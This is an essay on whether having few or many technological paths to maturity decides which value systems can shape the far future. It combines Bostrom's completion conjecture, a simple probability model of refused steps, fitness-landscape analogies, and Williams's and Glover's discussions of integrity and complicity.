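# Whether the Number of Paths to Advanced Technology Limits Which Values Can Shape the Far Future

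## The question and the ideas behind it

Technologies depend on one another. A telescope requires clear glass, a telegraph requires electricity, and a computer requires switching components. These examples come from Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on how the order of inventions affects their dangers. Suppose a society forbids generating electricity because it considers electric current sacrilege. Its people can still grind lenses, build steam engines and send messages between hilltops by semaphore. They can even calculate by machine. Charles Babbage had the idea of a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of one by 1991. Sandberg thinks the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made it. But the society will have no telegraph, radio or electronic computer, and every route to greater power that anyone has taken so far requires electricity.

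If there is no way round the ban, this society must either drop it or fall behind its neighbours. The same problem arises over the whole span of technological development. If every workable route to the most advanced technology includes a step that some people's values forbid, those values might have little influence on the far future, however many people hold them today. The number of routes matters because people who refuse a step on one route can take another, provided the routes have few steps in common. If there is only one route, nobody can reach that technology without taking every step on it.

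### Capabilities and technologies

All these routes end in technological maturity, the condition in which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is physically attainable. Such a civilisation need not be wise, kind or happy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) avoids the word "progress" in *The Future of Humanity* for a similar reason. Whether greater capability makes life better is an empirical question, and even if it usually has so far, it may not continue to.

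A capability, such as flight, differs from the technologies that supply it, such as propeller aeroplanes, jets, helicopters and balloons. Technologies that supply the same capability are substitutes for each other. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer, as Sandberg notes, and petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary. How much someone gives up by refusing a technology depends heavily on whether a substitute exists. People who objected to whaling when lamps burned whale oil had to give up a good source of light, but once petroleum products replaced it, they gave up almost nothing.

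Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include techniques, processes and institutions. His examples include the tractor, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of procedure for meetings. Strictly speaking, he adds, the technology is the transmissible information people need to make tractors, and the tractor itself is a product of it. A society that wants to refuse a technology may therefore be objecting to an institution as readily as to a machine, and destroying its machines does not get rid of the technology as long as someone somewhere still knows how to build them.

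### The completion conjecture

In his technological completion conjecture, Bostrom claims that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then someone will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and the materials that exist. Because of the opening condition, a civilisation that dies out or permanently gives up research is not a counterexample. The words "important" and "basic" also narrow the claim. Looser versions omit them, such as the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture*, in which the claim covers every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

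Bostrom compares research to sand pouring into a large box whose volume represents all possible basic capabilities. The direction of the stream determines where the first heaps form, but if the sand keeps coming, it fills the box. He gives two reasons why researchers should eventually reach even a neglected capability. They may find an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. An indirect route may give people who object to a particular technology the capability without the thing they object to. But if the direct route becomes easy enough, a handful of other people can develop that technology whatever the majority thinks.

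Bostrom describes how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would never produce it. It would have to be something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so that nobody could build it by trial and error or assemble it from separately tested parts. A long series of difficult but feasible steps would not be enough of an obstacle, because it would only take a long time to complete.

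Alternatively, some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. Values could create such a gap if everyone refused the technology forever. Bostrom doubts that refusal on that scale is likely. Writing about a halt to technological development in general, he points out that unwillingness would first have to grow strong enough to overcome the present momentum of research. No country or underground movement could remain free to carry on, and the policy would have to hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond. His doubts apply with less force to a worldwide refusal of one technology, because people would have to give up less, especially if they had a substitute. They apply fully to the society that bans electric current, whose ban doesn't affect the conjecture because somebody else will build generators.

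The conjecture would plainly be false as a claim about machines. Sandberg points out that intelligent life has finite resources, because the expansion of the universe limits how much of it anyone can reach, and finite time, because protons probably decay. But the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components. A device with 100 parts, each of ten possible kinds, has 10^100 possible versions. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so there are fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

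Sandberg finds this complaint uninteresting because the claim is about capabilities. His test is whether an advanced civilisation has all the significant ones, or could acquire a missing one if someone, even a single person or a small group, needed or wanted it. This is a little weaker than Bostrom's wording, because a civilisation that could develop a technology but never does, since nobody wants it, passes Sandberg's test without having obtained the capability.

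Sandberg also remarks that the conjecture "is in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology". Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He accepts that it affects which technologies exist for a time, but if the conjecture holds, different histories eventually arrive at the same set. As he observes, most discussion of path dependence in technology has dealt with fairly short periods, so it is weak evidence for or against a claim about such a long timescale.

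### What the conjecture leaves open

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on an AI company's website, argues that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order, whatever people choose now. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's completion conjecture, which concerns only which capabilities eventually appear. Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might have replaced it.

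The claim that someone will obtain these technologies leaves open who that will be. "Someone" could be a world federation, a single state, or the descendants of people who conquered everyone that held back. The claim also leaves open the order in which the technologies arrive, which can affect who is around later. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and he thinks the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. Both histories could lead to the same medicine in the long run, but they would differ in which peoples were still numerous enough to have a say in how to use it.

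Civilisations with the same capability may use it differently, and Bostrom notes that a civilisation may obtain one and never use it at all. For example, two civilisations with the same knowledge of biology might both learn to stop ageing. One offers the treatment to everybody, while the other reserves it for a ruling family, which then never has to hand over power. In a shorter chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) describes a civilisation that spreads through space as a sphere of machinery, centred on Earth and growing at a good fraction of the speed of light. The process might look simple and predictable from outside, but the kinds of lives inside the sphere, if any, would depend on the starting conditions and on how the structure developed.

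Two civilisations could reach the same capabilities and use them for opposite purposes. But some value systems might never guide the use of such capabilities, because their holders would first have to acquire them.

### Steps, paths and influence

A value system is what a person, group or society wants to bring about, together with what it will not do to get it. For example, two societies may both want to end hunger, but only one may be willing to alter the genes of a crop to do it.

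A step is the development or adoption of one technology, or of an institution needed to use it safely. A path is an ordered series of steps from the present to technological maturity. Because order matters, a path with vaccines before ocean voyages is different from one with vaccines after them, even if all the other steps are the same.

A path is feasible if it is physically possible, discoverable from where a society stands, and survivable. A path that relies on a perpetual-motion machine is not physically possible. A path is discoverable if people can find each step from the ones they have already taken. Sandberg gives the example of Emanuel Swedenborg, who observed in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would require motors with enough force for their weight. A path that put the powered aeroplane before any such motor would not be discoverable.

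Survivability is the hardest condition to judge. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers the possibility that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default, and argues that stabilising such a world would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Sandberg illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons, which happen to need rare substances and expensive refining. Nobody could have known in advance that they couldn't be made from household ingredients. If Bostrom is right, a path through technologies of that kind is feasible only if it also includes institutions to contain them. People who put liberty or local self-government first may find those institutions harder to accept than the technologies themselves.

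The society that bans electric current can reach technological maturity only if some feasible path there doesn't require electricity. Such a path might begin with mechanical calculation, but nobody knows whether that would lead anywhere near maturity.

Such a society stands to lose influence. Shaping the far future means having durable influence over how people, or whoever comes after them, use most of the available resources. This requires much less than total control, since a value system can have such influence as one party to a lasting bargain. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* similarly counts a compromise among the dominant actors as a chosen future, even if it leaves none of them completely satisfied. A community that keeps its customs in one valley while others settle the galaxy survives but has little influence of this kind. Durability raises the separate problem of lock-in,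 an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

A group that refuses a technology does not always lose influence. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, oppose birth control, and Bostrom cites a 1985 paper for an average of nine children per Hutterite woman, enough for the sect to grow even though many members leave. But contraception may well not be a necessary step toward technological maturity, so the example has little bearing on groups that refuse necessary steps.

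### Where the argument comes from

The argument about paths and values has no canonical statement, so readers have to reconstruct it from works written for other purposes. Bostrom's conjecture is that the paths lead to a common destination, and Sandberg's chapter describes how technologies depend on and replace one another. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) explores futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates the kinds of being that people care about. Assadi discusses the evolutionary future, which competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

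*No True Scotland* makes the most explicit case for many paths. Drawing on surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies, the essay concludes that the "tech tree", the diagram of which technologies lead to which, has more viable branches than people tend to assume. It also addresses doubts about how far this conclusion applies to modern technology.

*Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of existential risk, criticizes this whole way of thinking. It argues that the field's prevailing approach seems committed to technological determinism, and that defining catastrophe as a loss of value ties the field to one group's values. The objection about values applies less to technological maturity, which is a measure of power, whatever the power is used for. The objection about determinism does apply to the completion conjecture. Bostrom says that one can give technology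 a large role in history without accepting any strong form of determinism, but his conjecture leaves people very little choice about which capabilities eventually arrive, unless they stop developing technology altogether.

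## The argument and a simple model of it

To keep things short, a value system "refuses" a step if the people who hold it would not take that step even when refusing put them at a disadvantage. The argument has four premises:

1. Some value systems would refuse certain steps.
2. Every feasible path to technological maturity includes such a step.
3. Those who refuse a step lose influence to those who take it.
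4. Only those who reach maturity shape the far future, and the values they hold at that point last.

It follows that the refusing value systems drop out, and have little or no influence on the far future.

If premise 1 were false, the paths would filter out nobody. People might disagree about everything else, but they would all take any step once they had enough to gain from it, so they could all reach maturity.

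For the argument to work, premise 2 must mean that the same value system rules out at least one step on every path, though the step can differ from path to path. Suppose there were only two paths, one requiring a permanent world police force and the other the genetic alteration of human embryos. Libertarians refuse the police force, and a church refuses to alter embryos. Every path then includes a step that somebody refuses, yet both groups can reach maturity, each by the path the other rejects. Only people who refuse both steps have no path left.

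The argument needs premise 3 because without it, people who stopped partway could live alongside those who went on and keep just as much land, wealth and influence. Schmookler explains why they might not, in an article drawn from his 1984 book on power and civilisation. He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another, all peaceful except one that wants to expand. It exterminates one neighbour and takes its land, then conquers another and transforms it to serve the conqueror. A third flees to a remote, undesirable place, and a fourth keeps its independence by copying the aggressor's organisation and technology. In all four cases the aggressor's ways spread, and no tribe can prevent this by choosing peace.

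Assadi gives farming as a historical example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than foragers, so they tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years, foragers migrated, died or took up farming, even though early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease.

Schmookler accepts that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them, so power doesn't explain everything. His mechanism applies only to steps that make a society stronger against its rivals. Some steps on the way to maturity might not do this for a long time, and people who refused them would lose little at first.

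Assadi names three conditions that could relieve people of competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Under any of these, refusers might keep their place. But if a world government protected them by banning the step for everyone, and every feasible path required the step, nobody would reach maturity.

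The argument requires both claims in premise 4. If people who stopped short of maturity could still shape the far future, perhaps through a treaty with those who reached it, falling behind would matter much less. And if the values present at maturity did not last, a value system could disappear and later return. Values can return in a way that extinct species cannot, because someone can read about an abandoned way of life in an old book and take it up again.

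Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can have extremely lasting effects, gives a reason to expect values to last. A society at technological maturity has discovered essentially everything it could, so no new invention can upset its arrangements. The essay compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. However, the end of invention would remove only one source of change. The essay also discusses rebellion, interference by outsiders, and new generations with different values, which would have to be dealt with separately.

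### Routes through a graph

Premises 1 and 2 together raise the question of how often a value system would rule out every path to maturity. We can model this with a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point represents the collection of technologies and institutions that a society has, and each line represents a step that adds one more. A path is a route along the lines from the present to maturity. If a society's values rule out a step, we remove every line that represents it. A society that keeps those values can still reach maturity if at least one path remains.

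Evolutionary biologists study a similar model. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) reviews models in which the points are gene sequences and the lines are mutations. A path is open if every mutation along it increases fitness, meaning reproductive success. In part of the formula, each intermediate point on a path survives with a certain probability, and the whole path survives with that probability raised to the number of intermediate points. The same reasoning applies to a series of steps that people may or may not accept. The formula also includes the probability that the fitness values come in rising order, which has no counterpart here, so the biologists' numerical results do not apply.

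For values, let *r* be the chance that a value system refuses any given step, and let each route have *k* steps. The chance of accepting one step is 1 − *r*. The chance of accepting all of them is (1 − *r*)^*k*, if each refusal is independent of the others. A route is therefore closed with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. With *n* routes that have no steps in common, the chance that all of them are closed is that figure raised to the power *n*. The chance of getting through is what remains:

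1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*)^*n*

Suppose that each route has 20 steps and that a value system has a 5% chance of refusing each step. With a single route, about 36% of value systems get through. With five separate routes, about 89% do, and with ten, about 99% do, because a value system only has to complete one of them.

These numbers only illustrate how the model works. Nobody knows how many steps lie between the present and maturity, and the result depends heavily on that number. With 100 steps instead of 20, and the same 5% chance of refusal, fewer than 1% of value systems get through on a single route. A value system then needs 117 separate routes to have an even chance of getting through on at least one.

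The online essay *Technology Forecasting* uses similar reasoning to criticise pessimists about new technology. Pessimists often pick one design, find a step that will probably fail, and conclude that the technology will never exist, even though only one approach needs to work. One of the essay's examples is the Manhattan Project, which tried several methods in parallel to produce material for an atomic bomb. Each method faced major obstacles, but at least one worked.

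The existence of many paths to a capability is a good reason to expect that someone will reach it, as Bostrom's completion conjecture claims. It is a weaker reason to expect the holders of any particular value system to reach it, because they can use only the approaches they find acceptable.

### Shared steps

So far, the paths in the model have no steps in common, which is unlikely for real technologies. A shared step is one that lies on every feasible path. Anyone who refuses to take it cannot reach advanced technology, however many paths there are.

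If all routes share five of the twenty steps and nothing else changes, a value system must accept all five, which has a probability of 0.95^5, or about 77%. It must also accept the other fifteen steps on at least one route. Adding routes makes the second condition easier to meet but doesn't affect the first, so the probability of meeting both can't exceed about 77%.

| Number of routes | No shared steps | Five of twenty steps shared |
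|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 89% | 74% |
| 10 | 99% | 77% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 77% |

Adding a second route makes a large difference in both columns, but after the first few routes, overlap matters more than number. With four entirely separate routes, about 83% of value systems get through, a higher share than with a million routes that all have five steps in common. A value system must refuse at least ten steps to be excluded from ten separate routes, but only one if all the routes share that step.

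Routes can also overlap even if no step is common to all of them. Suppose the twenty steps fall into four stages of five, with two separate ways through each stage. These combine into sixteen routes, and no step lies on every one. They let through only 81% of value systems, compared with 99.9% for sixteen fully separate routes, because someone who refuses at least one step in each of the two ways through a stage cannot get past it, whatever the options at other stages.

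*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) describes a more extreme case from biology. In one model, the positions in a gene sequence fall into separate blocks, and a path is open only if the part of it inside each block is open. When all those parts are open, evolution can interleave their steps in a huge number of ways. As the sequence gets longer, the expected number of open paths therefore grows factorially, while the chance that any path is open shrinks exponentially. The average is high because a few landscapes have an enormous number of open paths, while nearly all the others have none. So a large average number of paths doesn't guarantee that a typical traveller has any.

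Counting different orders as different paths is similarly misleading. If none of the twenty steps depended on any other, they could be taken in about 2.4 quintillion orders. But somebody who refuses one step refuses it in every order, so the chance of accepting all twenty is still 36%. Reordering helps only people whose objection to a step depends on what came before it, such as those who would accept a dangerous technology once an institution existed to control it.

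Krug and Oros mention a real case in which reordering mutations did not help at all. Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan strain of the COVID-19 virus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. A virus could acquire them one at a time in about 1.3 trillion orders. In the analysis that Krug and Oros cite, none of those orders increased the protein's binding strength at every step.

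One can therefore conclude little about values from the claim that there are many paths to maturity until one knows how the paths differ. If they differ mainly in timing, or in the details of a few early inventions, they may all include the same objectionable steps. Which steps they might share, such as the use of electricity, depends on how technologies rely on each other.

### Refusals that go together

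The formula assumes that refusals on different routes are independent. This is reasonable in the biological models because each point gets its fitness value from a separate random draw, so two paths affect each other's chances only through the points they share. A proof in *On the existence of accessible paths in various models of fitness landscapes* (2012) relies on this independence between groups of paths with no point in common. In the branching trees of *Accessibility percolation on n-trees* (2013), the correlation between two paths likewise depends only on how many points they share.

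People refuse technologies for reasons, and the same reason often applies to many technologies, so their refusals at different steps are not independent random draws. Someone who objects to killing whales can switch from whale oil to petroleum, but someone who objects to burning any fuel for light has to give up both, even though they are separate steps in the graph.

The Manhattan Project shows the difference between technical failure and moral refusal. It pursued several methods of producing bomb material, so if one had failed for technical reasons, another might still have worked. But a pacifist who refuses to build an atomic bomb refuses every method. The additional methods made it more likely that someone would build the bomb, without helping people who objected to having it.

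*Technology Forecasting* compares two ways of producing highly optimised human genomes, which show how a second route can help some objectors but not others. Iterated embryo selection would repeatedly turn stem cells into eggs or sperm and back, selecting embryos for desired traits over many generations. It probably depends on a single effective laboratory procedure for controlling the cells. Genome synthesis would assemble a chosen genome from scratch, and researchers can try many ways of doing it. Someone who objects to selecting among embryos might accept synthesis, but someone who objects to designing human beings would reject both, along with any other method.

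In the extreme case, every route has the same twenty kinds of step, and anyone who refuses one kind refuses it on every route. The chance of completing at least one route is then 36% whether there is one route or a thousand, even though no two routes share a technology. The real chance presumably lies between 36% and the much higher figures for independent refusals.

Refusals may also be concentrated in certain value systems. Suppose that half of the value systems refuse nothing and the other half have a 10% chance of refusing each step, so the average is still 5%. On a single route, 56% get through instead of 36%, because the permissive half always does. But with ten separate routes, only 86% get through instead of 99%, because the permissive half gains nothing from the additional routes and a strict value system has only a 12% chance of getting through on each. If real objections are concentrated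 in this way, the overall percentage can be high even though the strictest value systems do badly.

### Four ways a path can exclude values

The graph covers only refusal, where people could take a step but won't. A path can also exclude a value system by delaying the people who take that path, changing their values, or destroying them.

Delay affects people who would take every step, but more slowly than their rivals, perhaps because they insist on years of testing or a popular vote, or accept only a roundabout route. Krug and Oros discuss such detours in evolution, as does *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025). Each longer path is less likely to be open, but there are so many that allowing them makes it more likely that at least one path is open.

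The same could be true of paths to maturity, but those results concern only whether an open path exists, not how long it takes. If each step takes ten years, a route with thirty steps reaches maturity a century later than one with twenty. People on the longer route may arrive after others have settled who controls what. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly those others turn their lead into lasting power. The model ignores the delay and counts the latecomers as having reached maturity, so it overstates their chances of shaping the far future.

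The model also assumes that a society's values stay fixed as it develops technology. Hopster notes in *Future value change* that philosophers of technology are increasingly interested in how technology and values shape each other. A society might accept every step to technological maturity and still lose its original values along the way. Schmookler's fourth tribe keeps its independence by becoming more like the aggressor, and after enough generations it may no longer want the peace it once chose.

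Assadi points out that such changes can outlast the competition that caused them. If people later stop competing and choose their future deliberately, they will choose according to the values that competition produced. A value system can disappear this way even while its former holders and their descendants prosper.

Destruction works differently, because it threatens those willing to take a step. A feasible path is survivable by definition, but some who take it may still perish. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagines many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science and soon gain the power to alter their world. Some of these civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and survive the dangerous period, while others are less lucky or less prudent and perish. A value system that permits everything might do badly on such a path, and so might one that rejects the institutions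 needed to enforce limits.

The order of the steps also matters here, though it didn't matter to someone who refused one of them outright. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity and nuclear weapons. By the time they could fight a nuclear war, they might already have had settlements away from Earth, which would have made the war much less likely to kill everyone.

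If the people who take a step destroy themselves, those who refused it may be left to shape the future, which is the reverse of premise 3. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) discuss a galactic version of this in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* According to what they call the Sustainability Solution, civilisations that expand rapidly may face ecological collapse, while slower ones could be numerous but not have reached Earth yet.

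There is little evidence for such stories, since nobody has observed another civilisation. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) suggests a reason to be wary of Sagan's version, which is that it is convenient for people who want to believe that intelligent life is common. They have to explain why we have detected no signals, and the idea that most civilisations destroy themselves does so.

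Refusers can inherit the future only if they survive the disaster. A community that rejects nuclear weapons may still die in a war between countries that have them. Distance would protect a slow civilisation from the collapse of a fast one many light years away, but groups that share a planet have much less protection from each other's mistakes.

### Two effects of having more paths

If there are more sufficiently different paths to advanced technology, more value systems can shape the far future, and which ones do so depends more on chance and choice. These effects are easy to confuse, but the first depends on whether different groups can take different paths.

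Suppose there are 1,000 value systems and ten separate routes, each with the original 20 steps and a 5% chance of refusal at each step. Each route is open to about 358 value systems, and about 988 have at least one route open to them. If every group can follow its own route, all 988 get through. But if trade and war force every society to adopt what its neighbours adopt, the whole world has to take the same route, and only the 358 that accept every step on it get through. Another 630 drop out, although a different route would have been open to them.

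The formula therefore gives the share of value systems that could survive on at least one route, which may be far larger than the share that do survive. If everyone must take the same route, having ten to choose from changes which value systems are likely to survive but not how many. Variety increases the number of survivors only if groups can take different routes without the first to arrive overwhelming the rest. Premise 3 is therefore relevant again, as are the conditions under which people can resist competitive pressure.

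When there is only one path to advanced technology, chance and choice have little effect on which value systems it filters out. In the graph, value systems that accept every step get through and the others fail, no matter who makes the discoveries or when. But an early accident or decision can determine which ones succeed when there are several paths.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were replayed with a slight change near the start, evolution would take a radically different course. Clancy, in a newsletter essay, asks the same question about technology, and whether a parallel history would have produced the wheel, steam engines or the internet. Bostrom allows that there may be important "bifurcation points" in technological development, where history could go either way and lead to quite different technological systems. Even if both branches eventually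 supplied the same capabilities, only one might include a step that a certain religion forbids. If the values present at technological maturity last, the religion's influence millions of years later could then depend on which branch people happened to take.

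## Which value systems would refuse a step

A religion that forbids a technology may still adopt it once abstaining puts it at a great enough disadvantage. Premise 1 is that some value systems would hold out even then. Whether they would depends more on the kind of objection people have than on how strongly they object. Someone who objects calmly may be following a rule that allows no exceptions, and a furious objector may still accept a good enough offer.

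### Four kinds of refusal

A side constraint is a rule that forbids an act no matter how much good the act would do. A church might teach that nobody may redesign the human body, and forbid its members to alter the genes of embryos. Its bishops could agree that an alteration would prevent a painful disease and still refuse to allow it. The rule covers only what members do themselves, so it doesn't require them to make altered embryos as rare as possible. A group with that aim might even alter embryos in its own laboratory to win customers from a competitor that altered far more genes. The church's rule would forbid this.

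Other people dislike a step but would take it for a good enough reason. The philosopher Jonathan Glover describes such a case in a 1975 paper that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). When he hears about medical experiments on animals, he may feel strong revulsion. But when he thinks about their importance for medical research, that feeling conflicts with others, and he may decide his first reaction was exaggerated. Someone who feels this way will welcome a substitute, such as tests on cultured cells, and will reluctantly go ahead if there isn't one. An animal-rights activist who considers all such experiments wrong objects to the same thing but has a side constraint.

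A society may also refuse a step because it fears the risk. For example, it may refuse to release an engineered microbe that might spread and ruin the harvest. Since it objects to the danger and not to the microbe itself, ten years of harmless trials could change its mind, as could an institution able to contain an outbreak. This kind of refusal usually delays a step without ruling it out. The exception is a step whose dangers nobody can test safely, because a single failure would destroy the society.

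Finally, some people reject technological maturity itself. Primitivists think that people lived better before industry, or even before farming, and want to return to that way of life. A cleaner or kinder route would not satisfy them, because it still leads to technological maturity. Some of them might tolerate a mature civilisation that left them a continent and stayed away. Others object to anyone having so much power over nature, so they refuse every path to it.

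Despite their different attitudes, the church, a squeamish doctor, a cautious geneticist and a primitivist might all support a ban on altering embryos. A poll showing 70% opposition would therefore be weak evidence of how many people would still refuse after their neighbours had gone ahead. Only the history of bans can show how well such refusals last.

### A decision in numbers

Suppose a step means a loss of 10 units on a group's own scale of value, and influence over the far future is worth 1,000 units. Taking the step raises the group's chance of having that influence by 5 percentage points. A group that weighs outcomes would expect to gain 5% of 1,000, or 50 units, and lose 10, for a net gain of 40, so it would take the step. It would do so even if the step raised its chance by only 2 points.

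A group with a side constraint against a step refuses it whatever the numbers are. If influence were worth a billion units instead of 1,000, the group would give up far more by refusing, but it would still refuse.

A group may also refuse a step because it fears the risk. Suppose the step would otherwise gain the group 40 units of value, but the group values its own survival at 10,000 units and thinks the step has a 1% chance of destroying it. The expected loss is 100 units, so the group refuses. If testing reduces the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 10 units, and the group accepts for a net gain of 30.

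The figure of 1,000 is wrong for primitivists. If they think any technologically mature civilisation is a disaster, a say in how to run it may be worth little or nothing to them, and the step is a pure loss. A few might take it anyway, planning to use the power they gained to dismantle the technology. But they would have to stop before maturity, while their rivals kept advancing.

Patience also affects whether a group accepts a step. Suppose a group values a benefit 1% less for every year it has to wait. If influence is a century away, the expected gain of 50 units is worth about 18 today, and the group still accepts. If the wait is longer than about 160 years, the gain falls below 10 units and the group refuses, even though it has no moral objection to the step. People with modest aims may refuse for a similar reason. If a fishing village only wants its bay to stay as it is, and values influence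 over the galaxy at 20 units, a 5-point increase is worth one unit to it.

Even patient, ambitious groups may refuse if too many steps are unpleasant. Suppose the 5-point increase comes only after twenty steps, and the group loses 10 units at each one. It would lose 200 units for an expected gain of 50, so it should refuse the first step. It should take that step only if fewer than five such steps are needed.

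These figures are invented, but they illustrate that value systems with side constraints or a rejection of maturity are the most vulnerable to the filter, because no gain in influence can justify the step. Value systems with patient, large-scale goals are the safest, because those goals make influence over the far future extremely valuable.

### Why very different goals can survive

Suppose one society wants to fill the galaxy with cathedrals, another wants as many happy people as possible, and a third wants to protect wilderness on every living planet. All three need energy, knowledge and security against attack. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to acquire some of the same means, because those means make success more likely for a wide range of goals. His list of such means includes better technology and more resources.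 He developed the idea in a 2012 paper about artificial agents, but the reasoning applies equally to people.

If the three societies have no side constraints, they may all take the same steps and still disagree when they reach advanced technology. The filter could therefore leave many different final goals while removing most of the differences in what people refuse to do.

In *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how to study the future of values, John Danaher separates a moral theory's account of what is good or bad from its account of what is right or wrong. He argues that the first ultimately determines the second. People have to believe that animals can be harmed, for example, before they will recognise any direct duty towards them. But people who share an idea of the good can still disagree about what they may do to achieve it. Two societies might both want to end disease, but only one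 might be willing to experiment on prisoners. If medicine could not advance without such experiments, only the more ruthless society would make progress.

Instrumental convergence has exceptions. A monastic order that wants only to pray in its own valley has little use for a galaxy's resources, except perhaps to defend the valley. A value system can also forbid a means that would be useful to its followers. A pacifist nation would be safer with an army but refuses to have one, even if its citizens recognize the benefit.

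### George and the weapons laboratory

People who refuse a step often hear that refusing is pointless because someone else will take it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives a well-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons.

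George says no because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce overall, would obviously tell George to accept.

Suppose the 10 units in the earlier figures measure the harm that the step does to the world, and someone else will do the same harm if the group refuses. Refusing then prevents no harm, so accepting is better by the full 50 units. If the replacement would do 15 units of harm, accepting is better by 55. People who weigh outcomes therefore have a further reason to take the step if they expect a worse replacement.

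But this reasoning works best when there is only one job, because George then keeps the other man out by accepting it. A society that builds a weapon because its rival is building one usually doesn't stop the rival, and the world ends up with two arsenals. Its leaders may still think they need the weapon to avoid conquest, but they can't claim that the harm would have been the same if they hadn't built it.

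Politicians make a similar claim about selling arms. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen cites the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond as defending sales to oppressive regimes in this way. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen argues that the defence often fails, because the sales often do leave the regimes' victims worse off.

Glover takes seriously the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, but he sees that it could also excuse a hired killer, or the chief torturer of the South African police under apartheid. He also rejects the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry, and Glover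 holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a scientist can't excuse work on a terrible weapon merely because thousands of others also worked on it.

When someone else would do the same work, Glover considers the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can still do something more useful. He can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and his example may make such work slightly less respectable. His refusal may also encourage others to refuse, and theirs may encourage still more. But Glover admits that these effects won't always be large enough to justify refusing. They would be small for an obscure scientist, who might also have a large family to support and no other prospects.

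He doesn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" solves the problem. A country facing armed rivals might conclude that it should disarm, since the world would be better if everyone did. But if it disarmed alone, it could be annihilated. A value system that expects its rivals to take a step is in much the same position.

### Integrity and complicity

Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case. A utilitarian will say that the calculation already includes George's distress at working on weapons. Williams replies that the distress expresses George's belief that the work is wrong, and that his opposition to it is a commitment, which may be part of what his life is about. Williams thinks it is absurd, and an attack on a person's integrity, to demand that they set such a commitment aside whenever other people's plans make that the best way to increase total happiness.

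This gives a group a reason to refuse even if it expects its rivals to displace it. Living by a value is different from ensuring that it spreads, and Williams says that we are not primarily "janitors of any system of values, even our own". A pacifist community may foresee that its neighbours will absorb it, and still think it better to remain pacifist than to take up arms and survive. It has made no mistake by its own standards, but its values will have little influence on the far future.

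Williams doesn't say that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, though he doesn't find it obvious. Decisions about the far future might be more like Jim's case than George's, because so much is at stake. But Williams also asks how much it matters that the people in danger are actually there, rather than hypothetical or in the future. If Jim is moved by their presence, concern for people a million years from now may be less likely to make someone give up a commitment.

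Glover suspects that people who refuse in such cases may be keeping their own hands clean at others' expense. He discusses a principle drawn from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through one's own actions. Glover admires people who live this way, but he thinks it is easy to confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing that the action was right. He compares concern for one's own virtue to the behavior of an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her from a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

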